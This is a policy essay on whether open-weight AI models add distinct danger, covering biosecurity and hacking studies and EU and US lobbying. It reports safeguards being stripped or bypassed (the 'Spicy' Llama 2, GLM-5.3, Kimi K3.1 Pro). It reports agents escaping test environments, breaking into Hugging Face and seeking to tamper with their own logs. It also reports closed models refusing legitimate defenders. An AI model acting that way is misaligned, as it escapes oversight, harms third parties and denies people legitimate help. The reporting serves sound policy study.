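Many of the harms that concern these groups have little to do with whether a model is open. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and its co-signers described a hospital algorithm that was less likely to refer Black patients for care than equally ill white patients, and a property company whose chatbot turned away people with housing vouchers. An employer who screens job applicants with an open model can discriminate as easily as one who uses a closed model, and a rule against discrimination can bind both.

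The choice between open and closed models matters more when the person causing the harm is hard to find. A ban on sexual deepfakes works well against a company that offers an image generator, but poorly against someone who runs an open model on a laptop. The choice also matters for model deletion, one of AI Now's favourite remedies. The Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models trained on improperly obtained data, including in a case against the photo app Everalbum. But a company that has already published a model's weights can delete only its own copy.

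In its advice to the NTIA, EPIC (2024) recommended neither open nor closed models. It said that outsiders can assess an open model more easily, but that it is harder to establish who is liable when the model does harm. The reverse is true of closed models. EPIC thought the government's position should depend partly on whether assessing models or establishing liability is the greater obstacle to regulation. Open versus closed is therefore a secondary question for EPIC, but it still matters.

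### The openness groups' answer

Groups that favor open models concede much of the economic argument. Mozilla told the NTIA, citing Widder, Whittaker and West, that openness alone would not create a competitive market and that large companies might co-opt it. In *Open-Access AI* (2024), Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma likewise said that open weights were not a panacea for democratization or accountability.

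The groups reply that partial openness is still useful. Mozilla accused companies that argue for secrecy of trying to stifle competition and limit oversight. Even the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and its co-signers, who share many of AI Now's concerns, thought that published weights alone could make a model much easier to investigate, and that samples of the training data would help further. But their best examples needed more than weights. To assess a federal tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, researchers had to know that it was trained on records of rearrest, which partly reflect how the police treat different races.

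The case for choice is stronger. A start-up that builds on a closed model can lose access if its supplier sees it as a rival, and published weights remove that threat. The NTIA concluded that open weights were unlikely to have much effect on competition among developers of the most advanced models, but could increase competition among the businesses that build on them. It added that a very popular open model could also lead to uniformity. The Center for Democracy & Technology saw the same danger in everyone renting a few closed models.

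Widder, Whittaker and West are therefore right about who controls the industry, and the openness groups are right that customers are better off with a model's weights than without them. A government can accept both claims and still follow AI Now's programme, because it can enforce antitrust law while keeping it legal to publish weights.

### The safety groups' answer

For people who fear an AI catastrophe, a company's market share and the danger of its models are separate problems. Breaking up a dominant company would not stop a published model from helping someone make a biological weapon, or make it easier to control a model that acts against its operators' wishes.

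Vipra and Korinek, who both had ties to the Centre for the Governance of AI, give the clearest economic account of this distinction. They wrote that open models ease concerns about market concentration but increase the danger of misuse, and they proposed a separate remedy for each problem. Antitrust authorities would keep the market open to newcomers and stop the leading companies from extending their power into other industries. Regulators would treat the most advanced developers somewhat like public utilities, with standards for safety, privacy, price and access.

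The remedies can conflict. Vipra and Korinek warned that competition may push companies to release models sooner and spend less on safety, whereas a dominant company has more reason to be careful. But according to the Open Source Initiative, The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, told the NTIA that overly restrictive rules could concentrate the market and weaken efforts to make AI safer and more transparent.

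Independent testing would reduce the conflict, since no company could gain an advantage by skipping the tests. AI Now and many safety groups both want it, but they disagree about what the testers should look for. AI Now complains that the voluntary safety commitments companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 focused on dangers such as biological weapons and ignored privacy and the exploitation of workers. Some critics go further and accuse the funders of safety groups of diverting attention from present harms. A testing law would have to cover both discrimination and catastrophic risks to address the hospital algorithm, the landlord's chatbot and what MIRI fears most.

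## Is releasing weights a distinct danger?

A law that requires testing depends on good tests, and in 2023 nobody had a good test of whether publishing a model's weights is dangerous. Comparing people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet shows whether AI makes harm easier. Comparing an open model with a closed one whose safeguards work shows whether publishing the weights makes it easier still. Most of the studies that campaigners cite make only one of these two comparisons.

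### The 2023 hackathon

In October 2023 researchers from MIT and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, published an experiment on open weights, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023). They recruited 17 people around Boston, from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology. Each played a bioterrorist who did not hide their intentions, and had one to three hours to find out how to obtain a virus that had once caused a pandemic.

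The participants questioned two versions of Llama 2, then the largest model with public weights. One was Meta's chat model, and the other, "Spicy", was a copy that outside developers had fine-tuned to ignore its safety training. Meta's version refused almost every openly malicious request, while Spicy nearly always tried to help. All but one participant found Spicy much more helpful. Nobody came up with a complete plan, though one participant came very close.

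Participants had to make their malicious intent obvious because Gopal and colleagues wanted to imitate a future model with near-perfect safeguards, and Llama 2 reliably refused only obviously malicious requests. They concluded that even perfect safeguards would fail once the weights were public, since removing Llama 2's safeguards had cost about $200. Renting the computing power to train the model from scratch would have cost $3 million to $6 million.

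This is good evidence that releasing a model's weights lets people get around its refusals. It doesn't show that Llama 2 made an attack easier, because no group worked with a search engine alone. Gopal and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that people use chatbots for things they could look up because it is quicker and simpler, and that ease affects what people attempt. That may be true, but a search-only group would have measured whether the chatbot saved time and effort.

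They accepted that publishing the models of 2023 arguably did not yet do more harm than good, but predicted that publishing later ones would. They proposed that developers who publish weights, or fail to protect them from theft, should be liable for any catastrophe above a set size that the model causes, whoever carries it out, and should have to insure against this liability.

### The argument over the missing comparison

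A pseudonymous critic soon published an online essay attacking both the paper and the biological evidence that Seger and colleagues had cited in 2023. The critic argued that such evidence should be taken seriously only if a model provides information that people can't easily get from textbooks, videos or a search engine, and if the lack of that information is what stops people from making weapons. Someone who knows how an atomic bomb works still can't build one without refined uranium. Biological weapons may likewise depend on materials and laboratory skill.

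The critic judged that none of the published experiments met these conditions. Seger and colleagues had twice cited an earlier experiment by some of the hackathon's researchers, in which students without advanced scientific training asked chatbots how to start a pandemic. That experiment had no search-only group either. The critic also suspected that Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded the hackathon and several other groups involved, was paying for a conclusion it already wanted.

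One of the hackathon paper's authors replied, speaking only for themselves. The author conceded that a search-only group would have made the study much more rigorous, and said the team had considered including one but decided against it. The author also agreed that the paper did not show that the open models of the time made bioterrorism significantly easier for non-experts.

The author still defended the claim about future models, comparing a good model to a cheap expert who can tell a beginner how to check whether an experiment worked. The author asked whether people confident that AI would not help bioterrorists would also bet that it would have almost no effect on drug research.

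The critic answered that most laboratory questions are innocent in themselves, so a closed model would answer them too. This is hard to rebut, and the hackathon could not test it, because the participants had announced that they were terrorists, whereas a real terrorist would lie. The experiment therefore exaggerated the difference between open and closed models for anyone who could hide their purpose.

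Another reader countered the charge about funding by pointing out that Open Philanthropy had also funded research that found AI to be an unimportant contributor to biological risk and access controls to be an ineffective remedy. However, the critic had already noted that AI safety researchers had given little attention to another reassuring paper on the subject.

Someone who worked at SecureBio added that biosecurity researchers rely partly on evidence they consider too dangerous to publish. The critic replied that people who want laws based on secret information should make the rest of their reasoning easy to check, and should pay opponents they trust to examine it. Britain and the United States now have government institutes that test models on sensitive tasks and publish only general results, which partly addresses both concerns.

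### RAND's controlled study

RAND, an American research organisation, ran the comparison that the hackathon lacked. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, January 2024) reported no significant difference between the biological attack plans of people who used a chatbot and those of people who used only the internet.

Walsh (2024) explained the study's design in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The researchers recruited 15 groups of three to play the attackers, and each group planned one of four attacks. Every group could use the internet. For each attack, one group also had the first of two chatbots and another group had the second. Only four groups used each chatbot, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

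The RAND researchers acknowledged that their method was sensitive to differences between individuals, and wanted to repeat it with more people and more models. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, drew attention to this weakness. The person who posted it had probably helped spread earlier claims about the danger and thought it important to publicise a negative result as well.

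Walsh thought RAND may have overstated its results when it announced that large language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack. The groups had only written plans and had not tried to carry them out. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* describes a parallel study with a similar result, in which the improvements among people who used AI were too small to be statistically significant. OpenAI noted that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat, and that nobody had settled how large an improvement would be worrying.

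Both studies weaken the claim that the chatbots of 2023 were useful to terrorists. They don't address whether publishing weights matters, because neither compared an open model with a closed one.

### Biology since 2025

Those experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because later models know far more. In spring 2025 SecureBio introduced a test of laboratory troubleshooting meant to stump expert virologists even with internet access. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, concludes that models now outperform experts with doctorates at troubleshooting and at writing laboratory protocols.

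Open models are close behind the best closed models in practical laboratory knowledge. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on this before releasing it in August 2025, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and the best models came within five points of a human expert's estimated score.

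Answering questions well is different from helping a beginner do something, and two studies from February 2026 directly tested how much AI models help beginners. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with access to AI models answered just over 17% of biology questions correctly, compared with about 5% for beginners who had only the internet. These tasks can be done at a computer.

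The one exception was a long written task in virology, for which the researchers gave both groups the key scientific paper. The group without AI scored slightly higher (0.582 against 0.534), but the difference was too small to mean much. The researchers suspected that providing the paper had removed the hard part, finding it. If so, AI mainly helped beginners find and assemble published knowledge, as the hackathon paper had claimed. The result also supports the hackathon paper's critic, since a determined person might find the virology paper without AI.

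The other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), took place in a laboratory and randomly assigned 153 beginners to work with AI models or with the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Transformer reports that participants often named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

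This is the best evidence yet against the fear that AI lets untrained people do a virologist's work, but it can't rule out a large effect. So few people succeeded in either group that the results are compatible with AI doing anything from cutting a beginner's chances by three-quarters to multiplying them by 2.6. Among those who stayed to the end, 80% of the people with AI grew cells, against 63% of the others. That difference was statistically significant, but the researchers made several comparisons, so it could be due to chance.

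Beginners may also be the wrong people to study. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were more worried about people who already had some skill, such as a disgruntled researcher. In exercises that Google and Anthropic ran on their own models, AI generally made experts faster but tended to confuse novices. But people with the skill rarely want to use it for an attack. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedical science each year, and the deadliest biological attack in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people.

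The evidence about refusals is clearer. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2, the Chinese open model, blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, reported in August 2026 that the model refused none of the hacking and sensitive biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Someone who wants dangerous help from GLM-5.2 may therefore not need to modify it or hide their purpose.

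The studies leave open whether such help makes an attack more likely. Developers have begun to judge new releases against existing ones. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, rates a new open model's effect on biological weapons risk as "Limited", and outside evaluations supported its developer's conclusions. The developer compared Beam with 12 other open models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, in the biological tests. This is a reasonable way to estimate marginal risk, but it has the rising-baseline problem.

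The campaigns have also said little about specialized biological software, such as programs that predict protein shapes, which a rule written only for chatbots would not cover. Transformer reports that most of these tools are open source, and that a study by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found that those with more potential for misuse were no less available than the rest. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), written partly by developers of open models, urged governments to focus on such tools instead of on all general-purpose AI.

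### Hacking

The evidence on hacking is stronger because testers can watch a model carry out a whole attack on a simulated network, without having to guess whether good answers would lead to a working weapon. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains the July 2026 estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on networks. In one of them, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. UK AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it ran fewer network tests. The simulated networks also had no defenders.

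The open models were cheaper. A long attempt on the network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. UK AISI warned that the estimate did not predict whether open models would match the large improvements it had seen in closed models in April 2026.

Later that July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in Google's Chrome browser. It averaged 32.2%, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24.4% but well behind the leading American models at 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases and the Chinese models in none. But Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack on a company network once in ten tries, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping.

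By September the gap between the best open and closed models had narrowed. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, five months after Anthropic first announced that ability in Claude Mythos Preview. Simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but all of them failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

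The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells the closed models in the comparison, and they chose the techniques. They also acknowledged that GLM-5.3 can help defenders. But the British and American governments also found in their tests that Chinese open models readily assisted with attacks.

In October the research group Epoch AI estimated a similar lag by a different method. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, which would make it slightly weaker than Mythos Preview. This does not mean that the gap has widened since July, because UK AISI used different tests.

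A half-year lag matters only if defenders use it, and they don't always have that long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October study in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack. Open-source projects such as Firefox are especially exposed because they often publish a fix before most users have installed it.

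Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous by removing hacking material from its training data, according to Constantin (2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The model's score on one hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor had scored 33%, so the filtering slowed the improvement only slightly. In November, three researchers at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, found that they could bypass the model's safeguards on nearly all the harmful requests they tried (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*).

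In 2024 the Center for Democracy & Technology could fairly argue that closed models' safeguards broke almost as easily as those of open models. The 2026 tests suggest this is no longer true for hacking. As companies get better at refusing harmful requests and monitoring the use of their closed models, releasing weights adds more risk, because criminals without an open model would have to use a closed one that helps them less. For hacking, releasing the weights of a highly capable model is a distinct danger, though nobody has measured how much crime it causes.

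### The Hugging Face case

Stronger safeguards also block people with legitimate requests, as Hugging Face discovered in July 2026. OpenAI had given about 1,200 AI agents a set of tasks built from real software flaws. Some of the tasks were effectively impossible. According to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*, agents escaped their test environment, left notes for one another, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

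Hugging Face did not know at first who was attacking. Closed models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, refused to help its staff. Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did* reports that Yacine Jernite, the company's head of machine learning, said the guardrails could not determine whether the company was defending or attacking. Jernite said the staff contained the attack very quickly after switching to GLM-5.2. Hugging Face advised other companies to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an incident.

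Running GLM-5.2 also kept the stolen credentials and attack data on the company's own systems, which is harder for closed providers to offer. But they can fix the refusals by vetting defenders, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted users within days of the attack, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*.

Analysts who spoke to CNA disagreed about the lesson. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, thought that restricting defenders put them at a disadvantage when attackers could get capable models. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, wanted companies to control who gets which abilities instead of simply dropping their safeguards.

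Like the 2023 hackathon, the case is limited as evidence because it had no comparison. Nobody knows how long the investigation would have taken with ordinary security software, or with a closed model whose provider had agreed to help. Hugging Face also makes its money from open models, although OpenAI's quick offer of special access suggests that the refusals were a real problem.

### What outside scrutiny has found

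Openness groups also claim that published weights let outsiders find faults, and outsiders have now found many in open models. UK AISI, CAISI, SaferAI, Anthropic and FAR.AI all reported problems in Chinese open models during 2026. In August a security company said Kimi K3 had escaped from a British government test environment, according to The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*.

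Many of these findings did not require the weights, because a tester can measure how well a model hacks, or how often it refuses, through a paid service. The deeper tests that the Center for Democracy & Technology described do require the weights, and UK AISI says some of its own research on transparency does too.

Outside researchers have also examined closed models in detail when the developer cooperated. METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, published an independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August. They found that at least a fifth of OpenAI's agents had shown an interest in tampering with the records of what they had done. To find this, they needed the agents' records, which OpenAI held and which published weights would not have included.

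No one seems to have counted the serious faults that researchers found only because they had the weights, or how many of those a developer or user then fixed. Such a count would strengthen the openness groups' argument.

### What a decisive study would measure

For biology, a decisive trial would give the same harmless laboratory task, one that needs the same skills as a dangerous one, to four groups:

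- people with the internet and no AI model
- people with a closed model as its developer sells it, who hide their purpose as a real attacker would
- people with the best open model after someone has removed its safeguards
- people with the best closed model, with its safeguards switched off by the developer

If people with the open model did better than people with only the internet, AI would be making the task easier. If they also did better than people with an ordinary closed model, releasing the weights would be adding to the danger. Results from people using an unrestricted closed model would show roughly what open models could do about half a year later. The trial should include people with some biology training as well as beginners, and it should measure whether they complete the work, since a good written plan is little proof that they can.

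*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* recommends many of the same features, including clear controls, realistic conditions and a precise account of how AI would lead to physical harm. Supporters of open models could therefore accept this design. They and their opponents would also have to agree beforehand on how large an improvement would justify restrictions, which OpenAI did not settle in its study.

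The main obstacle is the number of participants needed. If about 5% of beginners succeed without AI, the standard calculation shows that a trial needs about 435 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 10%. A trial with four groups would need more than 1,700 people, while the largest laboratory trial so far had 153. Researchers could use fewer people if they recorded how far each person got and how long each step took, but partial progress is a less direct measure of danger.

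Hacking would need a different kind of study, because attacks are common enough to count. Investigators could record which intrusions involved an open model, how soon attackers exploited a flaw after a fix was published, and how long users took to install it. They would also need to record how often defenders used an open model and whether a closed one had refused their requests. This record would include the Hugging Face case.

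The laboratory trial published in February 2026 tested models from mid-2025, and open models were catching up with them by the time it was published. In both fields, researchers can use a trial of an unrestricted closed model to warn governments about future open ones only if they finish it within a few months of the model's release.

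## Campaigns in Brussels and Washington, 2023 to 2024

Governments made their first decisions about open models before anyone had run trials like these. When European negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, the hackathon was two months old and RAND had not yet published its study. The US Commerce Department had both when it asked for public comment in February 2024, but they did not settle the question. Nonprofits lobbied in both capitals, and both outcomes were more favorable to open models than the safety groups had wanted. But the openness groups had powerful allies, so their own influence is hard to measure.

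### Should the AI Act cover models at all?

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in 2021. The draft regulated AI by use. A company that sold software for a high-risk purpose, such as choosing whom to hire, had to meet safety requirements, but the developer of the model inside that software had no duties. The Council, which represents national governments, and the elected Parliament then had to amend the draft and agree on one text.

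In *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), the Future of Life Institute asked lawmakers to cover general-purpose AI by default, meaning systems that people can adapt to many tasks. Developers would have to assess how people might misuse a system, register it in an EU database and let an outside body check it before sale. The institute thought that leaving these duties to firms that build on a developer's system would burden the wrong companies. A small firm that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model can't see how the developer trained it or repair its faults.

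The institute made its case in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT made general-purpose systems famous, but it did not originate the idea. Slovenia had already put an article on such systems into the Council's draft while it held the rotating presidency, and the institute credited the German parliamentarian Axel Voss with proposing a version of its recommendation.

The institute justified the heavy duties by noting that almost all the original developers were large multinational companies from the United States or China. But the duties would also have applied to EleutherAI, then a group of volunteers with no legal entity, whose open model GPT-NeoX-20B was on the institute's list of influential systems.

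Late in 2022 the Council adopted a definition of general-purpose AI that expressly included open-source software. The institute's policy staff kept that wording in their advice to the final negotiators the next summer. In *AI Act Trilogue*, Brakel and Uuk (2023) also wanted developers to carry out "know your customer" checks, like those that banks make, for as long as a system was in use. If a customer was using the system dangerously, the developer would have to withdraw access, ask the customer to change course or take another suitable step.

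A developer that has published its weights has no list of customers and cannot withdraw access. Brakel and Uuk seem to have been thinking of paid services like OpenAI's, because they expected the checks to apply to only a select number of customers. Neither proposal mentions a ban on open weights, but on a strict reading, their definition and customer checks together would have made it nearly impossible to publish a general-purpose model lawfully.

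Groups with no interest in restricting open models also wanted the Act to cover general-purpose AI. The AI Now Institute argued for this in a 2023 brief that it wrote with researchers from the Mozilla Foundation, the Distributed AI Research Institute and elsewhere. More than 50 people and organisations signed the brief. Mark Surman, president of the Mozilla Foundation, said that systems like ChatGPT would certainly end up in healthcare and banking. Openness and safety groups in Brussels therefore disagreed mostly about which duties should apply to which models.

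### The campaign for an open-source exemption

In spring 2023 the European Parliament was preparing to exempt open-source AI components from much of the AI Act, but not foundation models, its term for large models that people adapt to many tasks. Open Future, a European think tank that promotes shared knowledge and open data, pointed out in *Concerns Over the Impact of the AI Act on Open-Source R&D* (2023) that neither the Commission's nor the Council's draft treated open-source AI separately.

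On 28 April 2023, LAION, the German nonprofit behind the LAION image collection, published an open letter to the European Parliament (*A Call to Protect Open-Source AI in Europe*, 2023). The letter warned that rules treating every foundation model as high-risk would drive out open-source research and leave Europe dependent on a few foreign companies. *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* asks lawmakers to exempt open-source models, where appropriate, from rules meant for closed models that companies offer as a service, and to match the duties on a model to its actual risk. It also asks the EU to build public supercomputers where researchers could study large open models under supervision.

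Most of the letter's supporters were academics, including the directors of several German research institutes, but they also included the German AI Association, which has more than 400 member companies, and Robin Rombach, a co-developer of Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION's images, so some supporters had a direct interest in the outcome. LAION wrote to the Parliament again in September, and its *Towards a Transparent AI Future* (2023) compared the security of open models to that of the Linux operating system.

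The most detailed proposal was a joint paper published on 26 July 2023 by GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons, EleutherAI, LAION and Open Future. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and Hugging Face are companies, and the other four are nonprofits. Open Future's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023), which announced the paper, says the six groups wrote it because of the Parliament's new rules for foundation models.

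Their objections were practical. EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, the paper itself, goes through duties that a company could meet and a volunteer project could not:

- Developers would need a quality management system, which usually takes dedicated staff and a finished product to check against a standard.
- They would have to record the energy a model used in training, though volunteers usually train on borrowed computers and only the owner can measure it.
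- They would have to keep documents for ten years, and an informal group might not last that long.

The six signatories proposed that every foundation model on the market, including open ones, should meet basic requirements for transparency, data governance, technical documentation and risk assessment. Heavier duties would apply only to models that developers sold or that crossed a threshold, which a new European AI Office would set and review. They also wanted lawmakers to make clear that people who build an open model together and post it in a public repository fall outside the Act.

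The two sides agreed on more than their rhetoric suggested. The Future of Life Institute wanted an AI Office too, and Open Future had written in May that foundation models carry risks that developers must address during research because nobody can fully address them later. But the institute wanted the same duties for all general-purpose systems. It feared that creating two classes would tempt companies to arrange their business to fall into the class with lighter duties.

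### The November reversal

The talks broke down on 9 November 2023 at a meeting of a Council technical committee. Several governments opposed any regulation of foundation models, and the Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the session two hours early. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), Germany, France and Italy had suddenly changed their position under pressure from national AI companies.

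In an informal paper, the three governments proposed that developers follow codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct* (2023). Agence Europe reported that companies would publish data sheets describing their models, the intended uses and the results of bias studies. The binding rules would apply to applications. Fortune (2023) explained that under this plan the Act would have covered ChatGPT in some uses but not GPT-4, the model behind it.

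The two companies that stood to gain most, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, both argued against regulating foundation models. Fortune reported that Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former French minister for digital affairs, led the company's lobbying. It also reported that the German government enthusiastically supported Aleph Alpha, which had money from the German companies SAP and Bosch. TIME reported that American technology companies had lobbied throughout to weaken the Act.

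The safety groups responded quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* called voluntary codes "weak substitutes for mandatory regulation" and warned that the law could become a paper tiger. On 28 November AI researchers sent the German government a letter opposing the change, according to Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law. Officials and parliamentarians had already met on 21 November to discuss a proposal that TIME called a setback for the Parliament, which had largely favoured strict rules for all foundation models.

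### What the Act says about open models

Negotiators reached a deal in December. The Parliament adopted the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, and the EU published it on 12 July, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*.

The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the current text. A developer of a general-purpose model has four main duties:

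- write technical documentation for regulators to see on request
- give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand it
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used in training

The first two duties do not apply to a model if the developer has published its weights and information about its architecture and use, and has released it under a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. The developer doesn't have to publish its training data or code, so the Act's test is looser than LAION's, which counted open data and training code as part of open source. It is stricter about licences. Meta's Llama licence, which makes very large companies ask for permission, probably does not qualify.

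Lawmakers kept the other two duties because, as they noted in *Recital 104*, publishing a model under an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about its training data or how the developer respected copyright. The Free Software Foundation saw the same weakness in open weights. Lawmakers accepted that publication can replace some paperwork, but only for the parts of a model that the developer publishes.

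The exemption also does not cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Regulators presume this risk when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American reporting threshold of 2023. Developers of these models must fulfil all the ordinary duties, test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Open release is still legal above the threshold, but it makes some of these duties harder, especially reporting incidents on other people's machines.

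Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists the Act's other open-source provisions. The Act does not cover open-source AI systems unless someone sells them for a high-risk use or they belong to a category that the Act bans or subjects to disclosure rules. A foreign developer of an ordinary open model does not have to appoint a representative in the EU. The table compares the main requests with the results.

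| Request | Who made it | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Binding duties for developers of general-purpose models | Future of Life Institute, AI Now, Mozilla | Yes |
| Coverage of open-source models | Future of Life Institute | Full coverage only above the systemic-risk threshold |
| Compulsory outside assessment before release | Future of Life Institute | No |
| Checks on customers throughout a model's life | Future of Life Institute | No |
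| Basic duties for most models and heavier ones for a few | The six signatories of the July paper | Yes, with fewer basic duties for open models |
| Exemption from rules meant for closed services | LAION | Two documentation duties |
| Public supercomputers for open research | LAION | Not in the Act |
| Codes of conduct instead of binding duties | France, Germany and Italy | No, but developers may use codes to show that they comply |

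The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, but the text of July 2026 still contains the same exemption and the same limit.

### Who moved the text

The Future of Life Institute wanted the Act to cover general-purpose models, and it does. That is poor evidence of influence, because the Council had started on the idea before the institute published its paper, and ChatGPT then gave politicians a reason to care. Requests that few others were making are better evidence. The clearest examples are the institute's proposals for customer checks and compulsory outside assessment, and neither became law. The institute may have had more success in keeping the subject alive during 2022, when few people outside the field had heard of foundation models, but nobody can show that from the final text.

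LAION's first letter had little visible effect. Two months later, the Parliament's official position still denied the open-source exemption to foundation models. The joint paper appears to have had more success, since the final Act has the two levels of duties its signatories had suggested. But as they pointed out, the whole Act already graded duties by risk, so negotiators could easily have arrived at two levels without the paper.

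The six groups had offered to accept technical documentation and risk assessment for every foundation model on the market, but the Act requires neither from an ordinary open model. Their proposal was more lenient towards developers who only posted a model in a public repository, because the Act would not have applied to them at all. Article 53 makes no general exception for volunteers. Still, lawmakers dropped duties that the groups were willing to accept, which suggests that the groups were not the main force behind the exemption.

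Unlike the nonprofits, the governments could vote in the Council. Four member states with more than 35% of the EU's population can block a law there, and Germany, France and Italy have about 47%, so they needed only one ally. The timing also suggests that the governments influenced the outcome. The Council and the Parliament had each agreed to regulate these models, and the talks were progressing until the three governments objected. Within two weeks the negotiators were discussing a weaker text.

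Even so, the Act imposes some binding duties on every model developer, and the governments had wanted none. They did win a narrower set of heavy duties, which at first affected only the very largest models, and a role for codes of practice. Mistral also gained from the open-source exemption, because it publishes the weights of many of its models.

It is less certain how far Mistral and Aleph Alpha persuaded their governments. The evidence is mostly about access and timing, and a government that wants a national AI champion could have taken the same position without any lobbying. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023), an earlier analysis of 505 submissions to a 2020 Commission consultation, suggests that the pattern was predictable. All kinds of organisation supported some regulation, but businesses wanted laxer rules than nonprofits, research institutes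 and unions did, and the difference was larger in countries with stronger AI industries. The study did not examine which organisations got their way.

The openness groups and Mistral were also partly on the same side. Three people from Mistral signed Mozilla's joint statement on openness in the same weeks that the company was fighting the foundation-model rules. A lawmaker who heard from both may have respected the academics more but considered the company more important. Most likely, the nonprofits supplied the reasons for an exemption, and the governments' threat to block the law made negotiators willing to grant it.

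### The question Washington asked

The American consultation was simpler, with much less at stake. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required the Commerce Department to consult companies, academics, civil society and others on the risks and benefits of "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights, and on suitable policy. The order proposed no restrictions, and the NTIA would advise the president after the consultation.

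The order defined "dual-use" narrowly. It covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed very well at tasks posing a serious security risk, or that someone could easily modify to do so. These tasks included helping amateurs make biological or chemical weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control. Many people who replied wrote about open models in general, including much smaller ones that the order did not cover.

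The NTIA opened the consultation in February 2024. On 5 April it announced that it had received 332 written comments (NTIA 2024). The Open Source Initiative reported 362, but the NTIA repeated 332 in its final report.

Most of the organisations that replied wanted to keep open models legal. They included openness groups such as EleutherAI and the Wikimedia Foundation, and trade bodies such as the US Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers and the Information Technology Industry Council. Meta, IBM, Microsoft, Uber and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator took the same position, as did two organisations on the political left, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for American Progress.

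MIRI and the Center for AI Policy asked for restrictions on the most dangerous models. Most others who asked for them were also nonprofits focused on AI safety. Some groups took positions in between. The Future Society, for example, wanted the government to set risk thresholds, though it worried about market concentration. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and campaigners together, wanted safeguards for both open and closed models in proportion to their risk.

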